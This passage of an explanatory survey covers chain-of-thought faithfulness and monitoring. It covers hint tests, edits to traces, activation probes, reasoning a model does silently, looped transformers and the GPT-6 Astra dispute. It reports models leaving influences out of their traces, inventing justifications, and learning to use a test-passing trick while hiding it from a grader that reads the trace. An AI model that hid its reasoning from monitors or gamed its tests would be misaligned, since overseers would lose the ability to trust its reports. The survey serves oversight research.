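OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was an extreme case. A keyword appeared in 93% of its traces but in none of its 819 final answers. Someone who sees only the answers will therefore miss most of these influences. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the keywords include common words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which are more likely to appear by chance in a long trace than in a short answer. The gap also doesn't show that the models were concealing anything, since there is little reason to discuss a hint in a short answer to a multiple-choice question.

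### What counts as a mention

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) judged the same 10,276 traces in three ways. Searching for set phrases gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%. Passing the remaining traces to a panel of three language models raised the rate to 82.6%. Using Claude Sonnet 4 as the only judge gave the 69.7% reported above.

The methods disagreed most about the professor hint, with rates of 97.3% for the phrase search plus panel and 53.9% for Claude. Nearly all the traces mentioned the professor, but Claude often judged that the answer did not depend on the professor's opinion. The choice of method also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the panel and seventh with Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

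Other studies define a mention differently. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) counts any sign that the model was aware of the hint, including a trace that rejects it. Chua and Evans require the model to suggest that it would have chosen differently without the hint. Published rates for R1 alone therefore include 39%, 59%, 75% and 95%. A difference between two studies is weak evidence about the models unless the hints and the judging method were the same.

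### Switches the hint didn't cause

A model may also reach the hinted answer without using the hint. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) found this problem in an earlier Anthropic test, which gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet hints toward the right answers to questions it had got wrong. METR asked the model 198 GPQA questions twice without hints. It got 52 wrong the first time, but answered 16 of those correctly the second time. In a hint test, such cases would look like unacknowledged use of the hint. Chen and colleagues later corrected for random guessing among all the options, but a model that has narrowed the choice to two will guess right more often than their correction assumes.

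One solution is to use questions whose answers are hard to guess. *CRoS* (2026) adds hints toward wrong answers to open-ended questions that the model normally answers correctly. Another solution is to sample many responses. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) collects 200 or 500 responses per question for each condition. Its hints attribute the answer to a professor, a friend or a dog.

Repeated sampling shows how strong a hint's effect is, but it can't identify the individual responses that the hint changed. In an example from the LessWrong post, a model chooses B 30% of the time without a hint and 60% of the time with one. The hint therefore accounts for at least half of the B answers ($(60-30)/60$), but we can't tell which ones.

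Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI released a filter that removes questions where chance could explain the change. In the LessWrong post, this kind of filtering left, on average, only 3% to 5% of MATH problems and about 16% of GPQA questions for three distilled R1 models. The remaining questions also differed between models, which makes comparisons between models less reliable.

The hints are also artificial, since real users rarely include the answer with their questions. METR found that how often Claude mentioned a hint was sensitive to small changes in the hint's presentation.

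### Incomplete or unfaithful

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns against treating a model's chain of thought as an explanation of its answer. It found that 244 of 1,000 papers using chain of thought did this. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply that much of the evidence for this warning counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A short text must leave out much of what happens inside a model, so failing to mention a hint doesn't show that the written steps are false or irrelevant. They also found that changing the steps or the model's memory of them often changed the answer, even when the steps never mentioned the hint.

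To show that the omissions may come from limited space, they sampled many responses and measured the probability that at least one of $k$ mentions the hint. They call this faithful@k, after pass@k. With the professor hint, Google's Gemma 3 4B reached almost 90% at $k=16$, while two Llama models stayed below 50%. Extra samples hardly raised the probability for hints in tags or black squares.

The high figure for Gemma doesn't show that any single response is likely to mention the hint. If a model mentioned the hint in 13% of its responses to every question, the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses would be $1-0.87^{16}$, or 89%. Someone who read just one response would see no mention of the hint 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out the hint doesn't make the whole trace unfaithful, but a reader still can't learn from that trace that the hint influenced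 the answer.

### METR's case for reading traces anyway

METR argues that traces can be useful without being complete. A model can understand a hint like "the answer is A" in one forward pass, so it doesn't need to write about it. But planning a complicated deception or act of sabotage probably requires written steps, which should then appear in the trace.

To test this, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B clues that were harder to understand. One clue, in a note about a code change, gave the answer 4056 as 4002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. The questions were mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and the model had failed to solve each one in ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. Among 21,272 responses where the model needed written steps to understand the clue, METR found only three possible cases in which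 the trace neither showed those steps nor mentioned the clue.

This standard is looser than the one in the earlier tests. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes in its trace that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 to get 23. METR counts this trace as faithful because it shows the calculation, even though the dream is made up. Under a strict definition that requires the trace to acknowledge the clue, the models remained unreliable even with complex clues.

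METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the traces without seeing the clues. It detected 99.3% of the responses that used a clue, including nearly all those with simple clues, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. This result may be too optimistic because METR had to instruct the models strongly to use the clues, which can make a trace look odd, and because the responses without clues came from easier problems. METR acknowledges both limitations.

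Two 2026 papers dispute how far the argument extends. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* uses questions from Humanity's Last Exam on which written reasoning substantially improves accuracy. The hint is a pattern in the positions of the correct answers to earlier examples, and a monitor reading the traces rarely detects its influence. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* makes a similar case with remarks such as "I keep coming back to C."

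These findings don't directly contradict METR's claim, which is about influences that a model needs written steps to process. Solving the exam questions takes written reasoning, but picking up a pattern in the answer positions probably doesn't. The disagreement is mostly about how many harmful behaviours are complex enough to need written steps. METR accepts that simple ones, such as telling users what they want to hear or judging job applicants by a protected characteristic, may leave no sign in the trace.

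### Unfaithful reasoning without planted hints

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. The test used 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions. Each pair reverses a comparison, so one answer must be yes and the other no. One pair compares the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no when asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also answered no in 126 of 200 responses. The reasoning in one of these responses was that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents.

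The researchers flagged a pair if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors fit a general tendency to answer yes or no to that type of question. They flagged 13.5% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget. Claude's rate is low partly because it often declined to answer. With a larger budget, it declined less often and sometimes made up reasons for a yes or no, which raised the rate slightly.

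Reversing a question may also lead the model to use different facts, so inconsistent answers don't always mean that the model chose an answer first and justified it afterwards. But for the median model, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed in 18% of flagged pairs. Ambiguous questions could also cause inconsistent answers. After the researchers improved their filtering, the highest rate of inconsistency fell from 19.6% to 13.5% and the lowest from 3.2% to 0.04%. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining questions are ambiguous, which could account for some of the very low rates.

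They also found false claims in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. One problem is to find all positive whole numbers $n$ for which $2a^n+3b^n=4c^n$ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning off, tried only one combination of $a$, $b$ and $c$ for $n=2$. It then claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every $n$ from 2 upwards, but the response contains no such examination. The final answer, $n=1$, was correct, though in a separate conversation the same model judged the step invalid. Reasoning models took fewer shortcuts of this kind than chat models from the same three developers.

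Angdembay and colleagues examined about 1,300 chains of thought from four models. People had labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful, but these labels are judgements, since nobody knows what produced each answer. The labellers marked 45% of the chains with wrong answers as unfaithful, and 14% of those with right answers. When GPT-4o-mini judged the same texts, it was worse at telling faithful from unfaithful reasoning if the answer was wrong, which is when a warning would be most useful.

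## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

Hint tests show what a trace leaves out, but not whether the answer depends on what it contains. To find out, researchers change the trace and see whether the answer changes with it. There are four common changes, and an unchanged answer always has more than one explanation:

| Change to the trace | If the answer changes | If it stays the same |
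|---|---|---|
| Cut it short and force an answer | The missing part mattered | The model could already give that answer |
| Insert an error and let the model continue | The error threw the model off | The model ignored the error or repaired it |
| Paraphrase it | The exact wording mattered | The content was enough, or the model did not use the trace |
| Remove one step | The answer needed that step | The model did not use the step, or the other steps made up for it |

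### The 2023 experiments

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut, corrupted and paraphrased the written steps of a chat model with 175 billion weights. In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a TV, 24% of those own at least four, and the task is to find the share of the population that owns at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in its written steps, the model went on to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

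How much the answer depended on the written steps varied greatly between tasks. The steps changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. This dependence had little to do with how much the steps improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, the steps raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on them more than they did in any other task except algebra. Paraphrasing the steps made almost no difference to accuracy, so their wording probably did not contain a hidden code.

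Larger models depended less on their written steps. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion weights more often than those of the model with 175 billion. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a more capable model can often answer without the steps.

### Errors that leave no mark on the answer

The chains of thought in those experiments averaged four sentences. Reasoning models write much longer ones and often check their work. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open reasoning models on 600 mathematics problems that all nine had solved. They altered each chain of thought at one of five points and had the model continue from there eight times. Some alterations were noise, such as random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. Others were wrong steps or invented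 mathematical facts.

The models nearly always recovered, although smaller models and early alterations led to more failures. The models often detected the alterations, and many continuations contained phrases of doubt such as "let me check". Some alterations more than tripled the length of the trace. Anyone who looked only at the final answers would have seen little effect and might have concluded that the answers don't depend on the trace.

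Paraphrasing lowered accuracy here, unlike in 2023. The paraphrased traces contained fewer phrases of doubt, and the models then wrote less. A model that continues from confident text may be less likely to check it, so a hidden code isn't needed to explain this result either.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to separate ignored errors from repaired ones. They inserted one error into a correct chain of thought, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The table shows how often the final answer was then wrong:

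| Task | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | R1's distilled 7-billion-weight Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language) | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

For Gemma, the tasks run from easiest to hardest, with accuracies of 87%, 75% and 58% before any change. The type of error explains little of the difference, because the same type, a changed number, led Gemma to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K and 64.5% on a harder arithmetic task. When two people checked a random sample of the results by hand, the rate on BIG-Bench Hard fell from 44% to 24%, partly because the software had marked some right answers wrong. That was still above MMLU's 15% and GSM8K's 0%.

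The attempt to tell ignored errors from repaired ones was less successful. A language model judge classified each continuation with a right answer as either silently bypassing the error or correcting it. The share classified as silent bypasses ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the judge's instructions.

A model can need its written steps even when errors inserted into them rarely change its answer. In Kurtulush's study, written steps raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K by 60 points, yet only 12% of the inserted errors led it to a wrong answer. A model can ignore one altered number, copy the right one from the question and write out the rest of the solution. Jia and Mu therefore go too far when they conclude that written steps are decorative on easy tasks. They also conclude that the steps start to affect the answer on hard tasks, but there a model near the limit of its ability may fail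 after any disturbance, whether or not it followed the faulty step.

Similar caution applies to the low figures for the distilled model. Jia and Mu changed the steps the model wrote after its reasoning trace. If the trace was still in the context, the model could have read the right answer there.

### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, offer a definition that doesn't depend on any one test. In a faithful response, information should pass from the prompt $P$ through the chain of thought $C$ to the answer $A$, with no shortcut from $P$ to $A$. They set three conditions:

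- **Sufficiency.** The trace determines the answer, so the remaining uncertainty $H(A\mid C)$ is low.
- **Completeness.** Once the trace is known, the prompt adds nothing about the answer, so $I(P;A\mid C)=H(A\mid C)-H(A\mid P,C)\approx 0$.
- **Necessity.** Changing the trace changes the answer.

Take the earlier question about the temple-mound builders, and suppose that half of the prompts add a professor's opinion that the answer is Hohokam. Without the hint, the model argues for Mississippian and chooses it. Here are four invented ways it could respond to the hint:

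| Trace when the hint is present | $H(A\mid C)$ | $I(P;A\mid C)$ | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for Mississippian as before, but the model answers Hohokam | 1 bit | 1 bit | No |
| Says that the professor's opinion settles it, and the answer depends on this sentence | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Says the same, but the model would answer Hohokam without the sentence | 0 | 0 | No |
| Argues for Hohokam from archaeology alone, and the answer depends on the argument | 0 | 0 | Yes |

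In the first row, the same trace comes before both answers, so the two are equally likely given the trace alone, and only the prompt determines which one the model gives. The last row meets all three conditions, yet a reader of the trace would never learn about the professor. The conditions test whether the answer comes through the trace, not why the model wrote that trace.

To measure completeness and necessity, Jia and colleagues prevent the answer from drawing directly on the prompt or on the trace, then calculate how far its probabilities move:

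$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A\mid P,C)\,\|\,p(A\mid C)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A\mid P,C)\,\|\,p(A\mid P)\big)$$

A small first value suggests that the trace is complete, and a large second value suggests that it is necessary. The block is imperfect because the model's internal activity at the trace's positions can still carry information from the prompt that isn't written in the trace. They also measure how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the prompt and in the trace.

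These measures were checked on two models whose answers had changed after a hint. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89% of its traces, and a distilled R1 model did so in 54%. The sensitivity measures also rated Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but the second formula gave the opposite order. This is a weak check because, with only two models, a useless measure would get the order right half the time.

### Answers that exist before the text reveals them

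Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity as it writes. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small networks that predict a model's final answer from its activity so far. They applied the probes to DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, and compared the results with forced answers and with a language model that read the trace and reported any answer indicated there.

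On MMLU questions, the probes and forced answers were accurate from the start, long before the text indicated an answer. On the harder GPQA Diamond, the probes, forced answers and reader all started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measure this contrast by the difference between how fast the probe and the reader improve along the trace. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For gpt-oss, the two values were closer, at 0.435 and 0.227.

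In one example, R1 answered an MMLU question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe predicted R1's answer with over 90% confidence before the trace began. R1 still wrote text that the researchers call performative, saying that it needed to recall the term and going through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

However, the probe can become confident in an answer that R1 later changes. On a question about Python 3, R1 at first followed the rules of Python 2, and the probe reached 90% confidence in that answer. At step 38, R1 took the difference between the versions into account and changed its answer, and the probe's prediction changed too. Stopping the trace at 90% confidence would have kept the first answer. On average across MMLU, though, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy.

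Phrases expressing doubt or sudden realisation were less than half as common, per step, in traces where the probe was confident throughout. This suggests they often reflect real uncertainty. But the researchers found no consistent link between when a phrase appeared and when the probe's prediction changed.

*MicroLens* (2026) gives an example from a much smaller model, Gemma-3-4B. "Canberra" was already the top candidate in the model's later layers at the question mark, before the model had written "Australia" in its reasoning. A model that can answer without reasoning may still follow reasoning it is given. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) gave models other models' reasoning on arithmetic problems, including reasoning that led to a wrong answer on ten problems the models could solve unaided. The study concludes that the supplied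 reasoning clearly affects the output.

A probe can show that an answer is present but not that the model uses it. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) therefore changed Qwen3-4B's internal activity as it worked through chains of two to six look-ups among invented words. Where the model had written an intermediate result, they replaced the activity with activity recorded when the result was a different word. The final answer switched to the one implied by the new word in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when the replacement was at a random position.

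Editing the written word switched the answer more often, in 88.2% of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the model relies on its steps. But the replacement they compared it with affected only one layer and left the original word in the text, so it may have switched fewer answers because it was a weaker change.

Their results also complicate the link between difficulty and dependence on the written steps. Qwen3-4B depended on its steps about equally at every task length. The weaker Qwen3-1.7B depended on them less as the task got harder, with the rate falling from 68% with two look-ups to 30% with six.

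### Which steps matter, and whether a reader can tell

Removing single steps seems the most direct way to find the important ones. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 16 models this way in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*. On GSM8K, removing a step changed the answer 5% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6, 9% for GPT-5.4 and 88% for o4-mini. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the high figures to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

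That explanation is doubtful. The DeepSeek models they count as trained this way have 32 and 70 billion weights, the sizes of R1's distilled versions, which were trained without reinforcement learning. The figures for o4-mini also look wrong. When it judged from a single step whether a film review was positive or negative, it gave its original answer only 1.6% of the time, while random guessing would match it about half the time. Many of its responses were probably blank or in a format the grader could not read.

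Deleting a step also understates its importance when the model can restore it. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that the content of a deleted sentence often reappears later in the trace. The study therefore also measures a sentence's effect when its content is missing from the whole trace.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used repeated sampling instead. They took 20 traces from a distilled R1 model, generated 100 continuations from each sentence, and compared the final answers when the model wrote that sentence with those when it wrote something different. Planning and backtracking sentences affected the final answer most. When they forced the model to answer after each sentence, calculations had the largest effects.

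Both rankings make sense. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Its reasoning first headed toward 20, counting four digits for each 6, but the right answer is 19 because the first 6 becomes 0110 and its leading zero is dropped. Deciding to check the result by another method could lead the model to the right answer. The calculations that followed would produce that answer, but the model would almost certainly write them once it had decided to check.

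Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, asked whether a reader can pick out the important steps. They define a step's importance as its advantage:

$$\text{advantage}(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

$V(s)$ is the probability that the model reaches the trace's final answer from point $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is that probability after the model adds step $a$. Both were estimated from 50 continuations. In one trace, the model wrote that it may have made an error in the problem setup, and the probability did not change. Later it wrote that the error may be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability rose from 52% to 94%.

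Only about 2% of the steps that Qwen3-1.7B wrote with reasoning off changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Language models asked to find these steps did poorly, and training them for the task helped mainly when the final answer was wrong. Of the 0.5% of steps that the stronger trained models rated highest, 55% to 60% were important when the answer was wrong, close to the limit set by measurement noise. When the answer was right, only 8% to 16% were important, against a limit of about 72%.

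The result is a reason for caution about judging steps by how important they sound, though people might do better than these readers. But advantage measures how much a step changes the likely outcome, so a necessary calculation that the model was certain to write has an advantage of zero. To predict advantage, a reader must know what else the model might have written, which the trace doesn't show.

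### What rewarding correct answers does

Because a verifiable reward depends only on the final answer, a model could improve without relying on its steps. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a chat model, Qwen2.5-3B, separately on 40 puzzle-like tasks. They measured causal importance by cutting each trace after every token:

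$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,p_T)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of the model's answer after the first $k$ of the trace's $T$ tokens, and JS is a distance that is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A score near zero means the model was about as likely to give its answer before the trace as after it. They also measured sufficiency by testing whether another language model gave the same answer from the trace alone as from the trace and the question.

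Training lowered causal importance on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On a task about transforming a grid of numbers, for example, accuracy could improve while the trace shrank to a vague plan or a partial restatement of the task.

The researchers then repeated the training with the model answering directly, without written reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained this way scored about 5 points higher on average than the one trained with reasoning, but on the other tasks it scored 18 points lower. The written steps therefore seem to have contributed nothing to accuracy on the first group of tasks, which included several grid puzzles.

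Two changes to training made the answer depend more on the written steps. The first was to fine-tune the model on reasoning written by o3-mini before reinforcement learning, which the researchers tried on eight tasks where causal importance and sufficiency were both near zero. With 64 examples, causal importance after reinforcement learning rose from about 0.05 to 0.4, and sufficiency from under 0.1 to about 0.65. Final accuracy also tended to rise with more examples. The second was to add either measure to the reward, which raised both measures and left accuracy about the same. This trains the trace directly, which OpenAI avoids. Jia and colleagues instead leave the reward unchanged and weaken the direct path from prompt to answer during training. Their models' traces then revealed more of the shortcuts the models took.

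The outcome-only results come from small chat models with short chains of thought. A large reasoning model working on a problem that takes thousands of tokens is less likely to find the answer without its written steps. But the results do show that a model trained to reason before answering does not necessarily use what it writes.

### Record, working memory or by-product

Researchers draw three main conclusions about what a trace is. The table shows how each fits the evidence:

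| Finding | Usable record | Working memory | By-product of hidden computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a written step often changes the answer | Fits | Fits | Hard to explain |
| The answer is often available before the text reveals it | Hard to explain | Fits if the model didn't need the memory | Fits |
| Traces leave out influences on the answer | Hard to explain | Fits | Fits |
| Another model can use the trace | Fits | Fits if the notes are in ordinary language | Hard to explain |

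METR's case for reading traces is a limited version of the first view, since it requires only that traces reveal complex reasoning. The GPQA Diamond results support it, because the text revealed the answer at about the same rate as R1's internal activity did.

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) defends the second view. It compares the model to a person who must solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. The notes only have to be useful to the person who wrote them. The paper also uses the Catalan numbers, each of which is calculated from all the earlier ones. The notes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 are needed to reach 42, but they don't explain how to calculate it. A program could also add 10 to every note it writes and subtract 10 when it reads them, and the notes would then mislead anyone else who read them.

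Current models don't seem to use such a code much. In 2023, paraphrasing the written steps barely affected accuracy, and Bachmann and colleagues found that a weak model can benefit from part of a stronger model's trace. The working-memory view fits the widest range of results, but partly because it predicts little. Under that view, a step can be essential or useless, and clear or misleading.

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) argues for the third view as a default. In this view, reasoning happens mainly in the model's changing internal states, which the text shows only in part. Wang argues that extra computation alone can't explain why particular internal states predict or change the answer, though the filler-token results suggest it could explain the gains on some tasks. Wang accepts that the text can play a larger part when a task forces the model to work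 through explicit steps.

Wang says it would count against the view if studies repeatedly found that changing the text has more effect than a matched change to internal states. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's look-up task produced one such finding, though the two changes were not fully matched. Jia and Mu also tried to alter how models respond to an inserted error by pushing the models' internal activity in a chosen direction. Pushing in one direction had no measurable effect, and a stronger version using eight directions changed the response in about a quarter of the cases where the model had followed the error. These experiments used small models and fairly crude changes, so they weaken Wang's default without overturning it.

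## Reasoning that is never written down

A trace can show only the reasoning that a model writes down. The rest happens inside forward passes, whose fixed depth limits how much of a problem a model can work out without writing. This limit has been rising for years as base models have improved. In 2026 OpenAI reportedly raised it further by changing the architecture of GPT-6 Astra.

### Three minutes of silent work

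*Think Fast*, a June 2026 paper by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, measured how long a task models can complete without written reasoning. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, and summarise the results in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Like METR's figures for agents, the results are given as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time humans need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Without written steps, GPT-5.5's horizon is about three minutes. The horizon of frontier models has doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019.

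They built the figure in four steps:

1. They collected 43 benchmarks on mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, tool use and safety-related questions.
2. They stopped the models from writing any reasoning before the answer, using prompts made for each benchmark and restrictions on the output format.
3. They estimated how long a person with a calculator, pencil and paper would need for each question. Some benchmarks came with recorded times, and the researchers ran small trials for others. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest from examples of human times.
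4. For each model, they fitted a curve of success against the logarithm of human time and found where it crosses 50%.

Such a curve has the form

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ the horizon and $b$ the steepness. If $h$ is three minutes and $b$ is 1, a model solves 92% of 15-second questions, 75% of one-minute questions and 20% of 12-minute questions. A three-minute horizon is therefore not a cut-off. The model fails some short questions and solves some long ones.

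Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty in tokens. They had OpenAI's o3-mini try each question eight times and used the length of its shortest successful trace as the measure. On this scale, GPT-5.5's horizon is about 1,500 tokens, or a little over two pages, and horizons double every 437 days. The two growth rates agree, which is reassuring because errors in the human times can't affect the token counts.

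The growth rate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days for the doubling time. Ward and colleagues' central forecast for 2030 is about 25 minutes, and the slow end of the interval gives almost 10 minutes. By the same arithmetic, the fast end would give roughly ten hours.

Human time is also a poor measure of reasoning on questions of fact, since a model may remember what a person has to work out. The benchmarks include some such questions, which could make the horizon too long. The horizon could instead be too short, because forced answers are an unfamiliar format for reasoning models, and because a test that allows no text before the answer misses any benefit from filler, which doubled DeepSeek V3's accuracy on chains of equations.

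Models can complete much longer tasks when they reason in writing. In METR's tests of software tasks with written reasoning, the horizon doubled every 182 days, about twice as fast as without it. The two trends separated after GPT-4, because most gains since then have come from reasoning in text. METR's horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was around 12 hours, 240 times GPT-5.5's three minutes without written reasoning, though the two were measured on different tasks.

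Ward and colleagues think three minutes may be enough for a single decision, such as whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but they doubt it is enough for complex long-term plans. The three-minute figure measures how much reasoning models could do silently. Models may leave out less than that, since some write down reasoning they don't need to.

### Running the same layers again

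Recurrent depth lets a model do more work before each token. A model built this way, also known as a looped transformer, runs a block of its layers several times. Here is an invented model with 40 layers that runs the middle 20 three times:

> tokens so far → layers 1–10 → layers 11–30 → layers 11–30 again → layers 11–30 again → layers 31–40 → next token

1. The first ten layers turn the tokens into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, one for each position.
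2. The next 20 layers update these vectors.
3. The result goes back into layer 11 instead of on to layer 31, and the same weights update it again. This happens twice.
4. The last ten layers turn the final result into probabilities for the next token.

The computation passes through 80 layers in sequence, but the model stores only 40. Each token takes about twice as much computation as it would without the loops. The technique can still save money if a small looped model performs as well as a larger one or needs fewer tokens.

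In the earlier problem with three cups, a block that had learned to merge neighbouring swaps could do so on every loop, so each extra loop would double the number of swaps the model could follow. But with a fixed number of loops, the model still has a fixed depth, so it too would fail on a long enough list.

The idea is fairly old. Jiqizhixin's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, a Chinese translation of Raschka's article on Astra, mentions the 2018 Universal Transformer and Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model from 2026.

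Another design removes the written token altogether. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao and colleagues fed the vector from the model's final layer back in as the next input. Their method, Coconut, repeats this for several steps before the model returns to text. Choosing a token normally reduces the vector to one entry in the vocabulary. Coconut skips that choice, so more information can pass to the next step, but people can't read it.

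| Design, with 40 layers | Input to the next pass | Layers in sequence before a readable token |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | A token | 40 |
| Recurrent depth, middle 20 layers run three times | A token | 80 |
| Coconut, six vectors fed back | A vector, six times | 280 |

A model with recurrent depth still writes a token after every pass, and the number of loops limits how much it can compute between tokens. A chain of vectors could run as long as an ordinary reasoning trace without producing any text. Safety researchers call this kind of reasoning "neuralese".

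### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, shortly before the release of GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model but would make it reveal less of its thinking. An anonymous source identified the technique as recurrent depth, according to Hashim (2026) in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*. Dong (2026), in *OpenAI新模型“Astra”*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report, wrote that OpenAI was limiting the number of loops to keep the reasoning visible.

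Safety researchers were alarmed. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. But Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, found that several experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

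Pachocki replied that the computation depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Depth here means the number of operations that have to happen one after another before the model writes something. If GPT-4 had 40 layers, this limit would allow the three runs in the example above (80 layers) but not a fourth (100). Taken at face value, the statement also rules out long hidden chains like Coconut's. Hashim points out that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence.

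The reply is reassuring about the worst case, but a factor of two in depth may matter more than it seems. In He and colleagues' experiment, doubling a small transformer's layers roughly quadrupled the number of steps it could follow in one pass. Nobody knows whether large models behave the same way. GPT-4 is also an old point of comparison. Astra's depth relative to GPT-5.6 Sol would be more useful for understanding what changed, but Pachocki did not give it.

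Raschka doubts that looping explains why Astra's traces are shorter. He thinks a stronger model needs less text because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. He notes that GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody considers Sol less interpretable for using fewer. This is a good argument against treating short traces as evidence of hidden reasoning, but it doesn't rule out that looping contributes. Ruling that out would require comparing the same model with and without loops. Astra's system card acknowledges that its traces have become harder to monitor, but Raschka sees no evidence that the architecture is the cause.

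OpenAI promised to share more about the architecture later. In December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra only as "reportedly" a looped transformer. Outsiders don't know which layers repeat, how many times, or whether that number varies with the difficulty of the token. They also don't know the depth of Astra or GPT-4, so they can't check Pachocki's figure. *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts* (Chivers, 2026) therefore goes too far in presenting the extra hidden thinking as an established fact.

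### When training grades the trace

Training can also change what a model writes about its reasoning without any change to the architecture. Take the earlier Fibonacci program that passes its tests by a trick. Suppose four responses all use it. Two of the traces admit it, and the other two don't mention it. A grader that can see the traces takes off half a point for each admission:

| Response | Uses the trick | Trace admits it | Reward | Advantage in GRPO |
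|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.5 | −1 |
| 3 and 4 | Yes | No | 1 | +1 |

Training then makes the model more likely to use the trick without writing about it. A smaller penalty would give the same advantages, as with length penalties. A grader that judged only the programs would have scored all four responses the same.

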